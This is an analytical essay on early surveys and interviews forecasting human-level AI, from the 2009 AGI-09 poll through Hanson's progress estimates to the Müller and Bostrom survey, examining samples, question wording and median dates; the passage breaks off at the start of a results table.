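*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reduced this ambiguity by asking for dates at several levels of confidence. It surveyed 21 attendees of AGI-09, an AGI research conference held in Arlington, Virginia, in March 2009. The same three authors also described the survey in a 2010 magazine article (Goertzel et al., 2010).

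Ben Goertzel also chaired the conference. *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel 2009) calls the conference series the only major one wholly about creating AI with general intelligence at the human level and beyond. The organisers received 67 papers and accepted 33 as full papers. *Roadmap for Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel 2009) puts the attendance at 100. Most attendees were academics, and others came from start-ups and from companies such as Google and AT&T.

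### Who were the 21?

About one in five attendees answered the survey, but Müller and Bostrom list the response rate, the share of people asked who answered, as unknown. Goertzel and colleagues wrote that they surveyed "leading specialists" at the conference and posed their questions to 21 participants. They may have picked 21 people who all agreed to answer, in which case their own view of who was a specialist shaped the sample. Or they may have approached many more and heard back from 21, in which case willingness to fill in a long form shaped it.

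Eleven of the 21 respondents worked or studied at universities: six PhD students, four faculty members and a visiting scholar, all in AI or related fields. Three led research at independent AI organisations and three at information technology organisations. The others were two researchers at large corporations, a senior administrator at a non-profit and a software patent attorney. Seventeen said they were actively doing AI research. The group had more students than faculty members, so "leading specialists" is a generous description, although all of them had thought about AGI before.

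Baum and colleagues surveyed this group because few other people worked on the problem. They noted that human-level AI had been a core goal of AI research from the beginning but by then received only a fraction of the field's effort. A poll of AI researchers in general would therefore have reached mostly people with other specialities.

One blogger objected in *when will the computers get radically brilliant?* (2010) that people who doubt that general AI is possible don't go to a conference about building it. AI Impacts thinks AGI researchers probably have the most relevant expertise but are probably too optimistic about their own projects. Their answers alone aren't enough to work out how many years too early that optimism makes their predictions.

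According to Müller and Bostrom, the respondents filled in the questionnaire on paper and were not anonymous. Some may have been reluctant to tell the conference chair that his goal was a century away. But having names also let the researchers ask each person individual follow-up questions.

### A questionnaire borrowed from climate science

The method is called expert elicitation, in which researchers question specialists in a structured way to get probabilities for something nobody can yet measure. Baum (2010), in *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*, says the main model was a 2006 study in which Granger Morgan, Peter Adams and David Keith asked climate scientists how strongly airborne particles affect the Earth's heat balance.

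Those scientists could draw on measurements and physical models of what they were estimating, but nobody had anything comparable for human-level AI. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), Morgan distinguished between topics on which some experts know enough to make informed predictions and topics on which no such experts exist. AGI was the second kind of topic, and borrowing the questionnaire did not change that. Goertzel and colleagues told readers to take the answers with "multiple grains of salt" and said the results proved nothing about what the future would hold, but argued that expert opinion was still one of the best guides available.

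Respondents gave dates for four milestones:

- passing the Turing test
- solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, who is about nine years old
- doing scientific work worthy of a Nobel prize
- going beyond the human level to superhuman intelligence

For each milestone, respondents gave a best estimate and the years by which they were 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confident that AI would have reached it. They did this twice, once assuming funding stayed as it was and once assuming it increased enormously.

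The survey did not ask for a 50% date, and the 50% dates in later summaries are people's best estimates. AI Impacts compared each person's best estimate with their other dates and found only one that clearly did not fit. But this is a weak check, because a best estimate between someone's 25% and 75% dates could be either a true 50% date or the year that person thought most likely. Evidence from health research suggests that many people would give the most likely year. *Health Opportunity Costs* asked experts for their most likely value because experts are generally thought to find it easier to report than a median. When someone's probability stretches far into the future, the most likely year comes before the 50% date, so the published 50% dates may be somewhat early.

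### The dates

Assuming funding stayed the same, the median dates by which respondents gave AI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of passing the Turing test were 2020, 2040 and 2075, or 11, 31 and 66 years away. The wait until the 90% date was about 2.1 times the wait until the 50% date. The typical ratio for the RAND panels of 1964 was 1.8, so the 2009 respondents allowed slightly more room for delay.

The median estimates for when AI would have a 50% chance of reaching each milestone were 2030 for passing the third-grade exam and 2045 for Nobel-quality science. Readers of the chart in the 2010 article also reported how many people chose certain periods, but these counts could be off by one or two.

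Nine of the 21 respondents (42%) gave a best estimate of ten to twenty years for AI to pass the Turing test, and fifteen expected it to pass by the 2040s. In *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, destinyland counted seven people who expected Nobel-quality work within twenty years and five who expected superhuman intelligence in the same period. A blogger who discussed the article by Goertzel and colleagues counted eleven who expected superhuman intelligence by the 2040s and nine who answered "never".

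Nine respondents, more than two-fifths of the sample, said AI would never go beyond the human level. This is the most surprising result, because they were attending a conference whose stated goal included doing so. Almost everyone else expected it within forty years, and on these counts only one person chose a date after 2050.

Baum and colleagues said that most of the experts expected human-level AI within the coming decades and that all of them gave at least some chance of reaching some milestones by then. Goertzel and colleagues put that minimum at a 10% chance within a few decades, so even a confirmed sceptic could have met it by giving a 10% chance that some program would pass a third-grade exam by 2040.

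### Which milestone would come first?

Respondents agreed that superhuman intelligence would arrive last, or at the same time as another milestone. They disagreed about the order of the other three, which surprised the researchers.

The medians put the third-grade exam first, the Turing test second and Nobel-quality science third, but they can't show that most people expected that order. Suppose three people give these dates:

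| Respondent | Turing test | Nobel-quality science |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2040 | 2030 |
| B | 2050 | 2045 |
| C | 2030 | 2060 |

The median is 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality science, the same as in the survey, but two of the three people expect the science first.

Some of the 21 respondents argued that a machine would do great science before it passed the Turing test. Such a machine would have most of the intelligence it needed for the test, they reasoned, but would still have to learn to imitate human irrationality, emotion and error. One respondent added that people get bored, lose the thread of a task and care about sexual attraction. This respondent thought these traits would get in the way of science and saw no compelling reason to spend money on building them into a machine.

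Another respondent thought the school exam might come first because better language processing might be enough to pass it, even if no machine was as intelligent as a nine-year-old. On this view, the median of 2030 is a forecast of when software could pass the exam, and is weak evidence of when AI would have a child's understanding of the world.

Much of the disagreement probably arose because respondents had different versions of the Turing test in mind. The researchers told those who asked which version was meant to think of an hour-long conversation, since chatbots might use tricks to pass a five-minute one. The others had to decide for themselves. The respondent who had mentioned boredom and sexual attraction later identified himself on his blog, in a post about the article by Goertzel and colleagues. He had assumed that the judges would understand psychiatry, brain function and AI well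 enough to expose a subhuman machine fairly quickly.

He also found it odd that slightly more people expected a machine to pass the Turing test in ten to twenty years (42%) than expected one to match a third-grader in that period (38%). He suspected that others had been too impressed by ELIZA, a 1960s program that had fooled some people into thinking a human doctor was writing to them. But with 21 respondents, that gap is one person, and the median estimate for matching a third-grader was ten years earlier than the one for passing the Turing test.

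Later readers also disagree about what the researchers meant by the Turing test. Baum and colleagues wrote that, judging by human development, one might expect AI to take much longer to do Nobel-level science than to hold a social conversation, as in the Turing test. AI Impacts infers from this that they were thinking of ordinary conversation. Müller and Bostrom took them to assume that the test captures all of human intelligent behaviour and nothing else. This matters because AI Impacts' catalogue uses the Turing test dates as the survey's dates for human-level AI. If most respondents pictured an hour of ordinary conversation, their 2040 date was for something considerably easier than human-level AI.

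### What can 21 answers show?

Twenty-one people is a good number by the standards of expert elicitation. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* reports that a panel of practitioners recommended at least six experts and felt that the benefit of adding more began to drop off after twelve. That advice suits studies that need to cover the main schools of thought, but estimating the middle opinion of a research community takes more people, and the AGI-09 results are quite sensitive to who happened to answer.

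Three different answers could have made the published Turing test median of 2040 about ten years earlier or more, or up to nine years later. The median is the eleventh of the 21 dates. If three people with early dates had given late ones, it would have been the fourteenth date in the original order, which lies somewhere in the 2040s because fifteen people expected success by then. If three people with late dates had given early ones, it would have been the eighth date, which is about 2030 or earlier.

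If the 21 respondents had been a random sample of everyone working on AGI, the range between the seventh and fifteenth earliest dates would contain the whole community's median about 92% of the time. That range runs from about 2030 or earlier to some point in the 2040s. The sample was not random, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The median for the superhuman milestone is even more fragile. There were eleven dates by the 2040s, one later date and nine answers of "never", so the median is the latest of the eleven. If one of those eleven people had said "never" instead, the median would have moved to the single later date, and if two had, it would have been "never". Any median quoted for this milestone should come with the number of people who thought it would not happen.

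The answers can also show whether individuals were as unsure as the group was divided. For the Turing test, the median 10% and 90% dates are 55 years apart. The two medians may come from different people, but if everyone's own 10% and 90% dates had been less than 55 years apart, the medians would have been too. At least one person must therefore have given a range of 55 years or more, and many probably did.

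The middle half of respondents' best estimates for the Turing test ran from about 2030 or earlier to some point after 2049, a spread of at least twenty years or so. The typical respondent's own 55-year range isn't directly comparable, because it runs from 10% to 90% probability and so covers more than the middle half. If a person's probabilities follow a bell curve, a 55-year range from 10% to 90% corresponds to a middle half of about 29 years. The typical respondent's own uncertainty was therefore wide, and of roughly the same order as the disagreement in the group.

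This is better than experts often manage. *Health Opportunity Costs* cites evidence that people clearly tend to give ranges that are too narrow. But a wide range can't express how divided the group was about superhuman intelligence. Five people expected it within twenty years and nine thought it would never happen, so at least some of them must have been far too confident.

### More money, and many methods

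The dates above assume no massive increase in funding. When respondents imagined an extra $100 billion a year for AGI research, their dates moved by only a few years. Because of a typing error, some of them read $1 billion instead, which may have made the effect look smaller.

Many respondents thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers, and that a large budget would not produce such people. Several thought massive funding would slow the work by diverting scholars to making money and administration. One feared that it would corrupt the field and suppress dissenting views. Another argued that AGI would be built with tools developed from earlier tools, and that these would need time to mature regardless of funding. Several pointed to failed, well-funded efforts that had been guided by a single idea, including Japan's Fifth Generation computer project.

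Goertzel and colleagues thought these doubts were very likely sincere, because the respondents stood to gain most from the funding. That is a fair point, but the respondents might not have gained. Many feared that funders would choose the wrong projects, and a crash programme built around a rival's approach could have left them worse off.

Respondents could also be sceptical about $100 billion a year and still think smaller sums would matter a great deal. Several wanted modest grants for many groups with different approaches. One, who blogged about the survey, thought a well-designed project with $2–4 billion over ten years would almost certainly succeed. He would have started several teams on $10–30 million each, then moved money to those with the most promising results. He called the $100 billion figure "a little rich" and took it as a way of asking how fast AGI would arrive if money were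 almost no obstacle.

The answers on technical approach fit this preference for variety. The survey listed seven specific approaches, which were formal neural networks, probability theory, logic that handles uncertainty, evolutionary learning, a large hand-coded store of knowledge, mathematical theory and nonlinear dynamical systems. The eighth option was an integrative design that combined several of them. Probability theory attracted the most support among the specific approaches, but none had the strong backing of more than a few people. A strong majority favoured integration. This was the safest answer, since someone who expected a system built almost entirely on neural networks could still choose it. The answers show that few respondents would have bet on one method alone, but they reveal little about what respondents thought the finished system would look like.

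The questionnaire also covered whether the first AGIs would have physical or virtual bodies. A few respondents were very confident that robotics was the right path in the fairly near term, while the rest thought AGI could probably be built without it.

### Would it matter who built it?

The researchers asked each respondent to estimate the probability of a bad outcome for humanity in three scenarios, in which the first AGI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company seeking profit.

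Four people put the risk above 60% in all three cases. Only four gave the same figure for every developer, so most of the group thought it mattered who built AGI first, but they disagreed about which developer was the most dangerous. They disagreed partly because several respondents worried mainly about the AGI itself, and others about what the people controlling it might do. Those who worried about the AGI itself had less reason to distinguish between an army and a company.

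It is also unclear how bad an outcome had to be to count as harmful. One respondent predicted that within thirty years computers would do virtually all the intellectual work of doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers for pennies an hour. The respondent also expected cheap robots to reduce the value of physical labour, and almost all the decently paid jobs of 2009 to disappear. Goertzel and colleagues regarded this as disruptive but not necessarily bad, and another respondent thought AGI could bring great wealth, better health and a long, early retirement for everyone. Two people who expected the same future could therefore have given very different probabilities of harm.

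## What did the smaller polls and interviews of 2011 and 2012 add?

Goertzel polled the AGI community again in 2011, this time with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat. After AGI-11, that year's AGI conference, they emailed participants only two questions: when AGI would be "effectively implemented" and whether it would be a net positive event for humankind. According to Mills, 60 of the more than 200 people who had registered answered. If Barrat and Goertzel emailed all of them, the response rate was below 30%.

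Respondents chose between "before 2030", "2030–2049", "2050–2099", "after 2100" and "never". Nearly half chose "before 2030", and nearly 90% chose a period before 2100, so about 40% must have chosen "2030–2049" or "2050–2099".

Many respondents complained about the format in the comment box, and several wanted more or different options. The complaints were reasonable, because someone who expected AGI in 2015 had to give the same answer as someone who expected it in 2029, while people who expected it in 2029 and 2031 had to give different answers. The third period covers half a century. Just under half the answers fell in the first period, so the median is probably in the second, but it could be 2031 or 2045.

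The question about benefits was even less precise, because respondents could only answer "true" or "false". About 85% chose "true". A person who saw no danger would have chosen it, but so might well a person who saw a 60% chance of great benefits and a 40% chance of catastrophe.

### The Winter Intelligence survey

In January of the same year, Sandberg and Bostrom had asked for probabilities instead. They handed out a one-day poll at a conference on machine intelligence organised by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, where both worked. They collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%, which implies about 85 people could have answered.

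On the form, human-level machine intelligence meant a machine that could take over nearly all mental work from people, even work that depends on social skills, common sense or creativity in science.

| Chance of human-level AI | Earliest answer | Middle half of answers | Median | Latest date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2015 | 2020–2030 | 2028 | 2080 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2040–2080 | 2050 | 3050 |
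| 90% | 2050 | 2100–2250 | 2150 | 10,000 |

Two respondents thought human-level AI was impossible, and three more put the chance that it would ever exist between 50% and 90%, so none of the five could give a date by which they thought it 90% likely. Sandberg and Bostrom don't make clear whether their medians include these five. If not, counting them as later than every date given would move the 90% median from 2150 to somewhere between 2150 and 2250.

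Even without that correction, the 90% date was 139 years away and the 50% date 39 years away, a ratio of about 3.6, compared with 2.1 for the Turing test in the 2009 survey. The Oxford group thought a very long delay was much more plausible than the AGI researchers did, although the two groups' 50% dates were only ten years apart.

Sandberg and Bostrom called their participants "somewhat more pessimistic" than the 2009 group, especially about the 90% date. The difference comes partly from comparing different milestones. A machine with scientific creativity is closer to the 2009 milestone of Nobel-quality science, for which the median 50% and 90% dates were 2045 and 2100. Compared with those dates, the 50% date differs by five years, less than the decade to which most people rounded, but the 90% date is still far apart.

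The contrast with AGI-11 is sharper. Nobody in Oxford gave a 50% date before 2030, whereas nearly half of the AGI-11 respondents expected AGI by then. Some of them may have had a less demanding machine in mind, since Barrat and Goertzel let them define AGI for themselves. But it is hard to believe that definitions explain all of it, and both groups consisted of people interested enough in the subject to attend a conference about it. AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* argues that even the Oxford group probably expected AI sooner than equally expert people elsewhere, because a conference on the effects of AI attracts those who expect large effects soon. (AI Impacts also gives 2015 as the lower quartile of the 10% dates, but that was the earliest answer, and the quartile was 2020.)

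### Approaches, outcomes and backgrounds

The form also asked how closely the first human-level machine would resemble a human brain. Of the 32 people who answered, 8 expected whole brain emulation (a working software copy of a brain), 12 expected a design substantially inspired by biology, and 12 expected something completely artificial. If opinion among such people were evenly divided, 32 answers would split at least this unevenly about 60% of the time, so the group had no clear favourite. In 2009 a strong majority had favoured designs that combined several methods, but that question was about techniques, and a combined design could resemble a brain closely or not at all.

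Respondents thought industry, academia and the military were about equally likely to be the first developer, and small groups and open-source projects generally less likely. One pointed out that a government project would draw on industry and academia. Under "other", respondents suggested the finance industry and a narrow AI project that produced general intelligence by accident.

Each respondent divided probability among five possible consequences of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", which included existential catastrophe. The two extremes got the most weight. Sandberg and Bostrom found that many individuals gave strong weight to both extremes, so the result did not come from a split between optimists and pessimists. Respondents could not have expressed such uncertainty in answer to Barrat and Goertzel's true-or-false question.

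In answer to another question, respondents named milestones that would make them expect human-level AI within five years. These included a win in an Oxford Union-style debate, a machine with the intelligence of a toddler, AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones, and an AI that could work as an AI researcher. Quite a few respondents named an animal: a mouse, a rat, a dog, a monkey or an ape. They seem to have assumed that machines would approach human intelligence through roughly the same stages as evolution did. One respondent thought the milestone had already passed, and two could not name any.

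Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy, with the rest spread over other academic fields and business. Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant differences between these groups and concluded that views "did not link strongly to their formal background". But they list no test on the predicted dates, only on who would build the machine, what would follow, how brain-like it would be, respondents' expertise and one short-term prediction. The groups were also so small that only a very large difference would have been significant.

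For the short-term prediction, respondents estimated the chance that IBM's computer Watson would beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month. The overall median was 64.5%. The median was 50% among philosophers and 70% among people from general academia and business, but even this 20-point gap was not statistically significant. Watson won, though a single match can't show whether 64.5% was a good estimate.

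Sandberg and Bostrom also looked for links between answers and found three after correcting for the number of pairs they had tested. The strongest was that people with later 10% dates gave more weight to a neutral outcome. They warned readers to take all of the results with "a large grain of salt", partly because some participants had come in groups whose members presumably thought alike, so the 35 forms may contain fewer than 35 independent opinions.

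### Kruel's interviews

Alexander Kruel's interviews explain more than a questionnaire can about why people choose their dates for human-level AI, and about what those who refuse to choose one are thinking. In 2011 Kruel began emailing researchers to learn how academics saw the risks from AI, and he posted their replies on LessWrong, a community blog where many readers took those risks seriously.

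He had no fixed rule for choosing people. He wrote to researchers with many citations or a good reputation, to people he found on Wikipedia or by searching for technical terms, to people who had written relevant papers, and to anyone readers suggested. He also posted answers from people who approached him. He first wrote to Marvin Minsky, who never replied.

According to AI Impacts, the median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI were 2025, 2035 and 2070, from 37 participants. Thirty-seven is probably the number of people interviewed rather than the number of forecasts, because the list in Kruel's *Interview Series on Risks from AI* has 36 names, and at least six of those people gave no dates.

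Kruel also changed his question between interviews. He first asked for dates for "roughly human-level machine intelligence", but several interviewees objected to the phrase and readers urged him to replace it. He then asked about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and in the final version the AI could also be better than humans, "perhaps unevenly". The later wording leaves out social skills and physical work. Kruel always asked people to assume that there would be no global catastrophe and that political and economic development would be favourable. These differences may help explain why his 50% date of 2035 is the earliest in any of the polls that asked for three dates. About half of his participants worked on AGI, which probably contributed too.

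J. Storrs Hall, an independent scientist who had written a book on giving machines a conscience, answered 2020, 2030 and 2040 in Kruel's *Q&A with Experts on Risks from AI #3*. Pei Wang, who was building a general-purpose AI system, gave the same dates, except that his 90% date was 2050. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a 50% chance by 2028. According to TIME magazine, Legg had made that estimate about a decade earlier.

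Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of the field's founding researchers, answered 2030, 2050 and 2100 in Kruel's *Q&A with Experts on Risks from AI #2*. Hall's 90% date was therefore ten years earlier than Nilsson's 50% date. But Nilsson had changed the question to ask when AI could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. He thought intelligence had too many parts for a single date, since machines were already better than people at chess and calculus. One reader asked whether every occupation counted equally, an ambiguity that Müller and Bostrom later conceded in their own definition of HLMI.

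Those who gave no dates had different reasons. Peter Bentley of University College London called human-level intelligence "a largely meaningless phrase" and wished the field were on track to build something as clever as a frog. David Plaisted of the University of North Carolina thought human-level AI always arrives later than people expect, and had no idea how long it would take. Paul Cohen of the University of Arizona doubted that people wanted complete, autonomous machine scientists. He expected AI to remain a set of assistants for another few decades.

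None of these three sounds like someone with a 50% date of 2035. If the medians come from about 30 forecasts, and the six people known to have refused would all have given dates later than the median, including them would move the median three places later in the list. The published date is therefore probably too early even for the people Kruel interviewed. The answers were also not fully independent. Kruel's emails named the people he had already interviewed, and anyone could read their answers on the blog, along with readers' comments, some of which were harsh enough to put off other sceptics.

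How soon respondents expected human-level AI was not related to how worried they were about it. Nilsson gave a 90% chance that a machine able to do most jobs would become vastly superhuman within five years, but put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century at 0.01%. Cohen called that chance "near zero". Wang, whose dates were much earlier than Nilsson's, didn't think it made sense to give a probability.

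### Hanson's question about the past

Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, estimated past progress instead of asking for dates. In 2012 he returned to a conference on uncertainty in AI, a field he had known two decades earlier. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he judged that the field had come 5–10% of the way from where it was twenty years before to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference who had also been in the field for twenty years roughly agreed.

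He then asked researchers in other subfields the same question when he met them at conferences and private events, and kept adding answers until 2017. By then he had answers from 14 named people besides the first group.

If progress continues at a constant rate, the total time needed is 20 years divided by the share of the distance covered. An answer of 10% implies 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 years in total, of which 20 have already passed.

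| Share covered in 20 years | Total time | Time left | Date, counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 years | 80 years | 2092 |
| 10% | 200 years | 180 years | 2192 |
| 5% | 400 years | 380 years | 2392 |
| 1% | 2,000 years | 1,980 years | 3992 |

Most answers were between 5% and 10%. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, and Murray Shanahan said 10% for knowledge representation, the study of how to store facts so that a program can reason with them. Claire Cardie gave the highest percentage, 20% for language processing. Wendy Hall said less than 1% for computer-assisted training, and Aaron Dollar said the same for robotic grasping. Two people thought that programs for constraint satisfaction, or finding solutions that meet a set of conditions, had passed human level twenty years earlier. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and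 maybe many centuries.

There is a good case for asking researchers about the past, since they have watched their own subfield for years and nobody has seen the future of AI. AI Impacts also expects such questions to leave less room for optimism about researchers' own projects. Hanson's method is what forecasters call an outside view, an estimate based on how things have gone before instead of on a plan for the steps ahead. He also told people to judge their field as it was conceived twenty years earlier, because they might otherwise define it by whatever had worked since, which would make progress look faster than it had been.

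### Is progress a straight line?

The percentages can be converted into dates only if the rate of progress stays constant, and some of Hanson's respondents doubted that it was. Of the nine who gave a view on this, three reported no acceleration, two a slowdown and four acceleration. (AI Impacts' summary of these answers mentions only one person who saw acceleration, but its table lists four.) All four answered in 2014 or later, and three of them said that the acceleration had started only in the previous two to five years, so Hanson's first respondents, in 2012, could hardly have noticed it.

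Even modest compounding makes a large difference to estimates of the time remaining. Suppose a field starts with a score of 1, doubles its score every five years and needs 200 to match people. After twenty years its score is 16, which is about 7.5% of the distance. At the average pace of those twenty years, the field would need another 245 years to reach 200, but if it keeps doubling every five years, it will need only about 18.

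"At current rates" is also a less neutral assumption than it sounds, because the inputs to AI research were not constant. The computing power available to researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the two decades before 2012. If that growth helped produce a typical answer of 5%, then covering the other 95% in the same way would take nineteen more such periods and a 10<sup>57</sup>-fold increase in computing power, which is physically impossible. Progress might therefore slow down when computing stops getting cheaper, or the later stages might need far less extra computing than the straight line implies.

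A more basic difficulty is that "percent of the way" has no clear unit. Suppose a speech recogniser's error rate falls from 40% to 20% in twenty years, and the human error rate is 5%. The recogniser has covered 20 of the 35 percentage points, or 57% of the distance, and at the same pace has 15 years to go. It is equally correct to say that it has made one of the three halvings it needs, or 33%, and has 40 years to go. For reasoning by analogy, it is unclear what one would measure at all. Henry Kautz said in 2016 that language processing had come 10% of the way, half of Cardie's figure from 2013. At a constant rate, their answers imply waits of 180 and 80 years.

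Rounding also changes the dates a lot when the answers are small. A person who says "5%" might have accepted anything from 3% to 7%, which would give a total of about 290 to 670 years.

A date for one subfield also doesn't give a date for human-level AI. If human-level AI requires every subfield to reach human level, it will arrive only when the slowest one does. If one general method works across many subfields, we may learn little about the date from progress within each subfield as researchers defined it in the 1990s.

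Katja Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noted that Hanson's results fit badly with the other surveys, whose respondents expected human-level AI in only thirty or forty years. One explanation she considered was that the few people he asked happened to work in slow subfields or were hard to impress. That is possible, because he asked whoever he ran into. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) objected that participants in many of these surveys were not chosen by any objective criterion, and gave "people Robin Hanson happened to ask" as an example. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson still thought AI was at least a century away, despite the shorter forecasts.

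### The 2016 repetition

AI Impacts put a version of Hanson's question into its 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. Respondents named the area they had worked in longest. They then estimated how far it had come since they started, as a fraction of the distance from that starting point to roughly human-level ability at its tasks.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) extrapolates both sets of answers linearly. Hanson's answers give a median wait of 372 years from 2020, or 2392. A 5% answer from 2012 implies the same date. The 107 usable answers from 2016 give 36 years, or 2056. Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents said progress in their area was speeding up.

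Hanson's suggested explanation was that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. AI Impacts sorted the 2016 answers by experience and found a large difference.

| Time in the field | Respondents | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| At least 20 years (also counted in the row above) | 8 | 142 years |

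Newcomers and veterans could have given different estimates without disagreeing about anything, though newcomers may also have been too impressed by recent results. Suppose everyone thinks a field covered 10% of the original distance between 1996 and 2012, and another 10% between 2012 and 2016. A veteran who started in 1996 reports 20% in twenty years, which leaves 80 years at that rate. Someone who started in 2012 had 90% of the distance ahead and has seen the field cover a ninth of it in four years, which leaves 32 years. The 2016 respondents reported rates of progress over different periods, and for most of them that period was the recent boom.

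The sample was also limited to machine learning researchers, so it included nobody from reasoning by analogy or knowledge representation, two of the subfields in Hanson's list.

Eight people are too few to settle what veterans thought in 2016. Still, a wait of 142 years from 2020 corresponds to covering about 12% of the distance in twenty years, not much more than the 5–10% Hanson usually heard.

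## How was the 2012–2013 four-group survey run, and what did it find?

While Kruel and Hanson were questioning researchers one at a time, Müller and Bostrom sent the same short questionnaire to about 550 people. Some people then worried that machines would overtake humans within a few decades, while others treated the idea as science fiction, and the two philosophers wanted to know how expert opinion was distributed. They thought earlier polls had reached small, specific groups and that some had problems of method. They kept their main question close to the one in the 2011 Winter Intelligence poll so they could also see whether the answers changed over time. The invitation told people that Bostrom would also use the results in *Superintelligence*, which he was then writing.

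### The questionnaire

The form fitted on one web page. It began with the definition of HLMI, a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, followed by four questions about the future:

1. Which research approaches might contribute the most to developing HLMI? Respondents could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked.
2. By what year is there a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI exists? For each, respondents chose a year from 2012 to 5000 or ticked "never".
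3. If HLMI exists at some point, how likely is it that machines will greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years after that, and within 30 years?
4. If HLMI exists at some point, how likely is each of five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)"?

The questionnaire ended with three questions about the respondent and a box for comments. Müller and Bostrom kept it short to get more people to answer.

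They based the definition on what a machine can do because they doubted that anyone could measure intelligence on a single scale. To avoid siding with any camp, they also left out the terms "singularity" and even "artificial intelligence". But the form was titled "Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence", and the letter to the most-cited authors gave the full title of Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so its readers could guess that one of the organisers took the dangers seriously. The Future of Humanity Institute had already used the abbreviation "HLMI" in its report on the 2011 poll, where it stood for "human-level machine intelligence", a phrase the new questionnaire avoided.

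The question about approaches came first because Müller and Bostrom hoped it would make people think about what HLMI involves before they put a date on it. It is impossible to tell whether this worked, since everyone got the questions in the same order. A list of 14 approaches might remind some people how much is still missing and show others how many routes are open. Müller and Bostrom also wanted to check whether people who favoured a particular approach gave different dates. For example, someone who thinks a machine needs a body might expect a longer wait. They found no relevant correlations.

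The second question assumed no "major negative disruption" to science. This clearly excluded a world war that closed the laboratories, but probably not a collapse in AI funding like the one in the 1970s, since most of science would carry on. Respondents could therefore still allow for such a collapse in their dates. They could also allow for a sudden breakthrough, because the condition excluded only negative disruptions.

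### One definition, several machines

Many of the remarks in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* are about the wording. One anonymous respondent asked whether a separate program written for each profession would count, or whether a single system had to learn professions the way people do. If separate programs counted, this respondent thought machines might already have reached the target. J. Mark Bishop answered "never" because he thought HLMI would have to cover most professions simultaneously, and he could not seriously imagine an algorithm doing that. Two people who agreed about the technology could therefore give opposite answers because they read the definition differently.

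The anonymous respondent also pointed out that "most" depends on how one counts professions. The target is easier to meet if "scientist" counts as one profession than if nuclear fission researchers and hundreds of other specialists each count separately. Caspar Bowden wondered whether HLMI needed a robot body, because a program could plausibly be a typical accountant or lawyer but not a tennis player.

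Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, suggested a more precise version. His machine could do 95% of the occupations on the US government's list as well as the median person paid to do each one, after no more than six months of training. It could cost up to 10,000 times as much as the worker, so automating a job that pays $50,000 a year could cost up to $500 million. Müller and Bostrom did not mention cost, so both an enormously expensive laboratory system and an affordable replacement for office staff would fit their question. Those two machines could easily arrive ten or more years apart.

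### The four groups

The first invitations went to participants in "Philosophy and Theory of AI" (PT-AI), a conference Müller had organised in Thessaloniki in October 2011, more than a year earlier. Müller and Bostrom describe the participants as mostly theorists who did no technical work and were often critical of claims that AI would progress easily. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had been attacking such claims since the 1960s, was a keynote speaker. About 15 of the 88 participants had come for a workshop on philosophy and the web, and several of them did not answer the survey.

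The AGI group consisted of people who attended that year's AGI conference, a conference on the impacts and risks of AGI, or both. The two were held together in Oxford in December 2012, and only seven people attended just the second. Müller and Bostrom hosted the first conference and organised the second. They announced the survey at the meeting and sent it out about ten days later. The vast majority of the group did technical work.

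In April 2013 the questionnaire went to the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (EETN), which admits only published researchers. In May it went to the TOP100 group, the 100 living authors with the most citations in AI according to Microsoft's academic search engine. The TOP100 group was older than the average academic, mostly technical, and included many Americans. Müller and Bostrom assumed that most people in these two groups had never heard of them.

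| Group | Asked in | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | November 2012 | 88 | 43 | 49% | 25% |
| AGI | December 2012 | 111 | 72 | 65% | 42% |
| EETN | April 2013 | About 250 | 26 | 10% | 15% |
| TOP100 | May 2013 | 100 | 29 | 29% | 17% |
| All four | | About 549 | 170 | 31% | 100% |

Each person received up to two reminders and a personal link, which made it hard for outsiders to take part. The researchers had no individual addresses for the Greek group, so they wrote to the association's mailing list, which may be one reason so few members replied.

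Response rates greatly affected the make-up of the pooled sample. AGI attendees received a fifth of the invitations but gave more than two-fifths of the answers, while the Greek researchers received almost half of the invitations and gave 15% of the answers. The 170 answers probably came from slightly fewer than 170 people, because Müller and Bostrom sent one questionnaire to someone who belonged to two groups but counted the answer in both.

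Of the 170 respondents, 107 were computer scientists, 20 were philosophers and 14 were psychologists or cognitive scientists. On a scale from 0 to 9, respondents rated their expertise at an average of 6.3 in technical AI work and 5.9 on the survey's questions.

### When did they expect HLMI?

Each cell below gives the median date, then the mean, with the standard deviation in brackets. The standard deviation measures, in years, how widely the answers spread around the mean.

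| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
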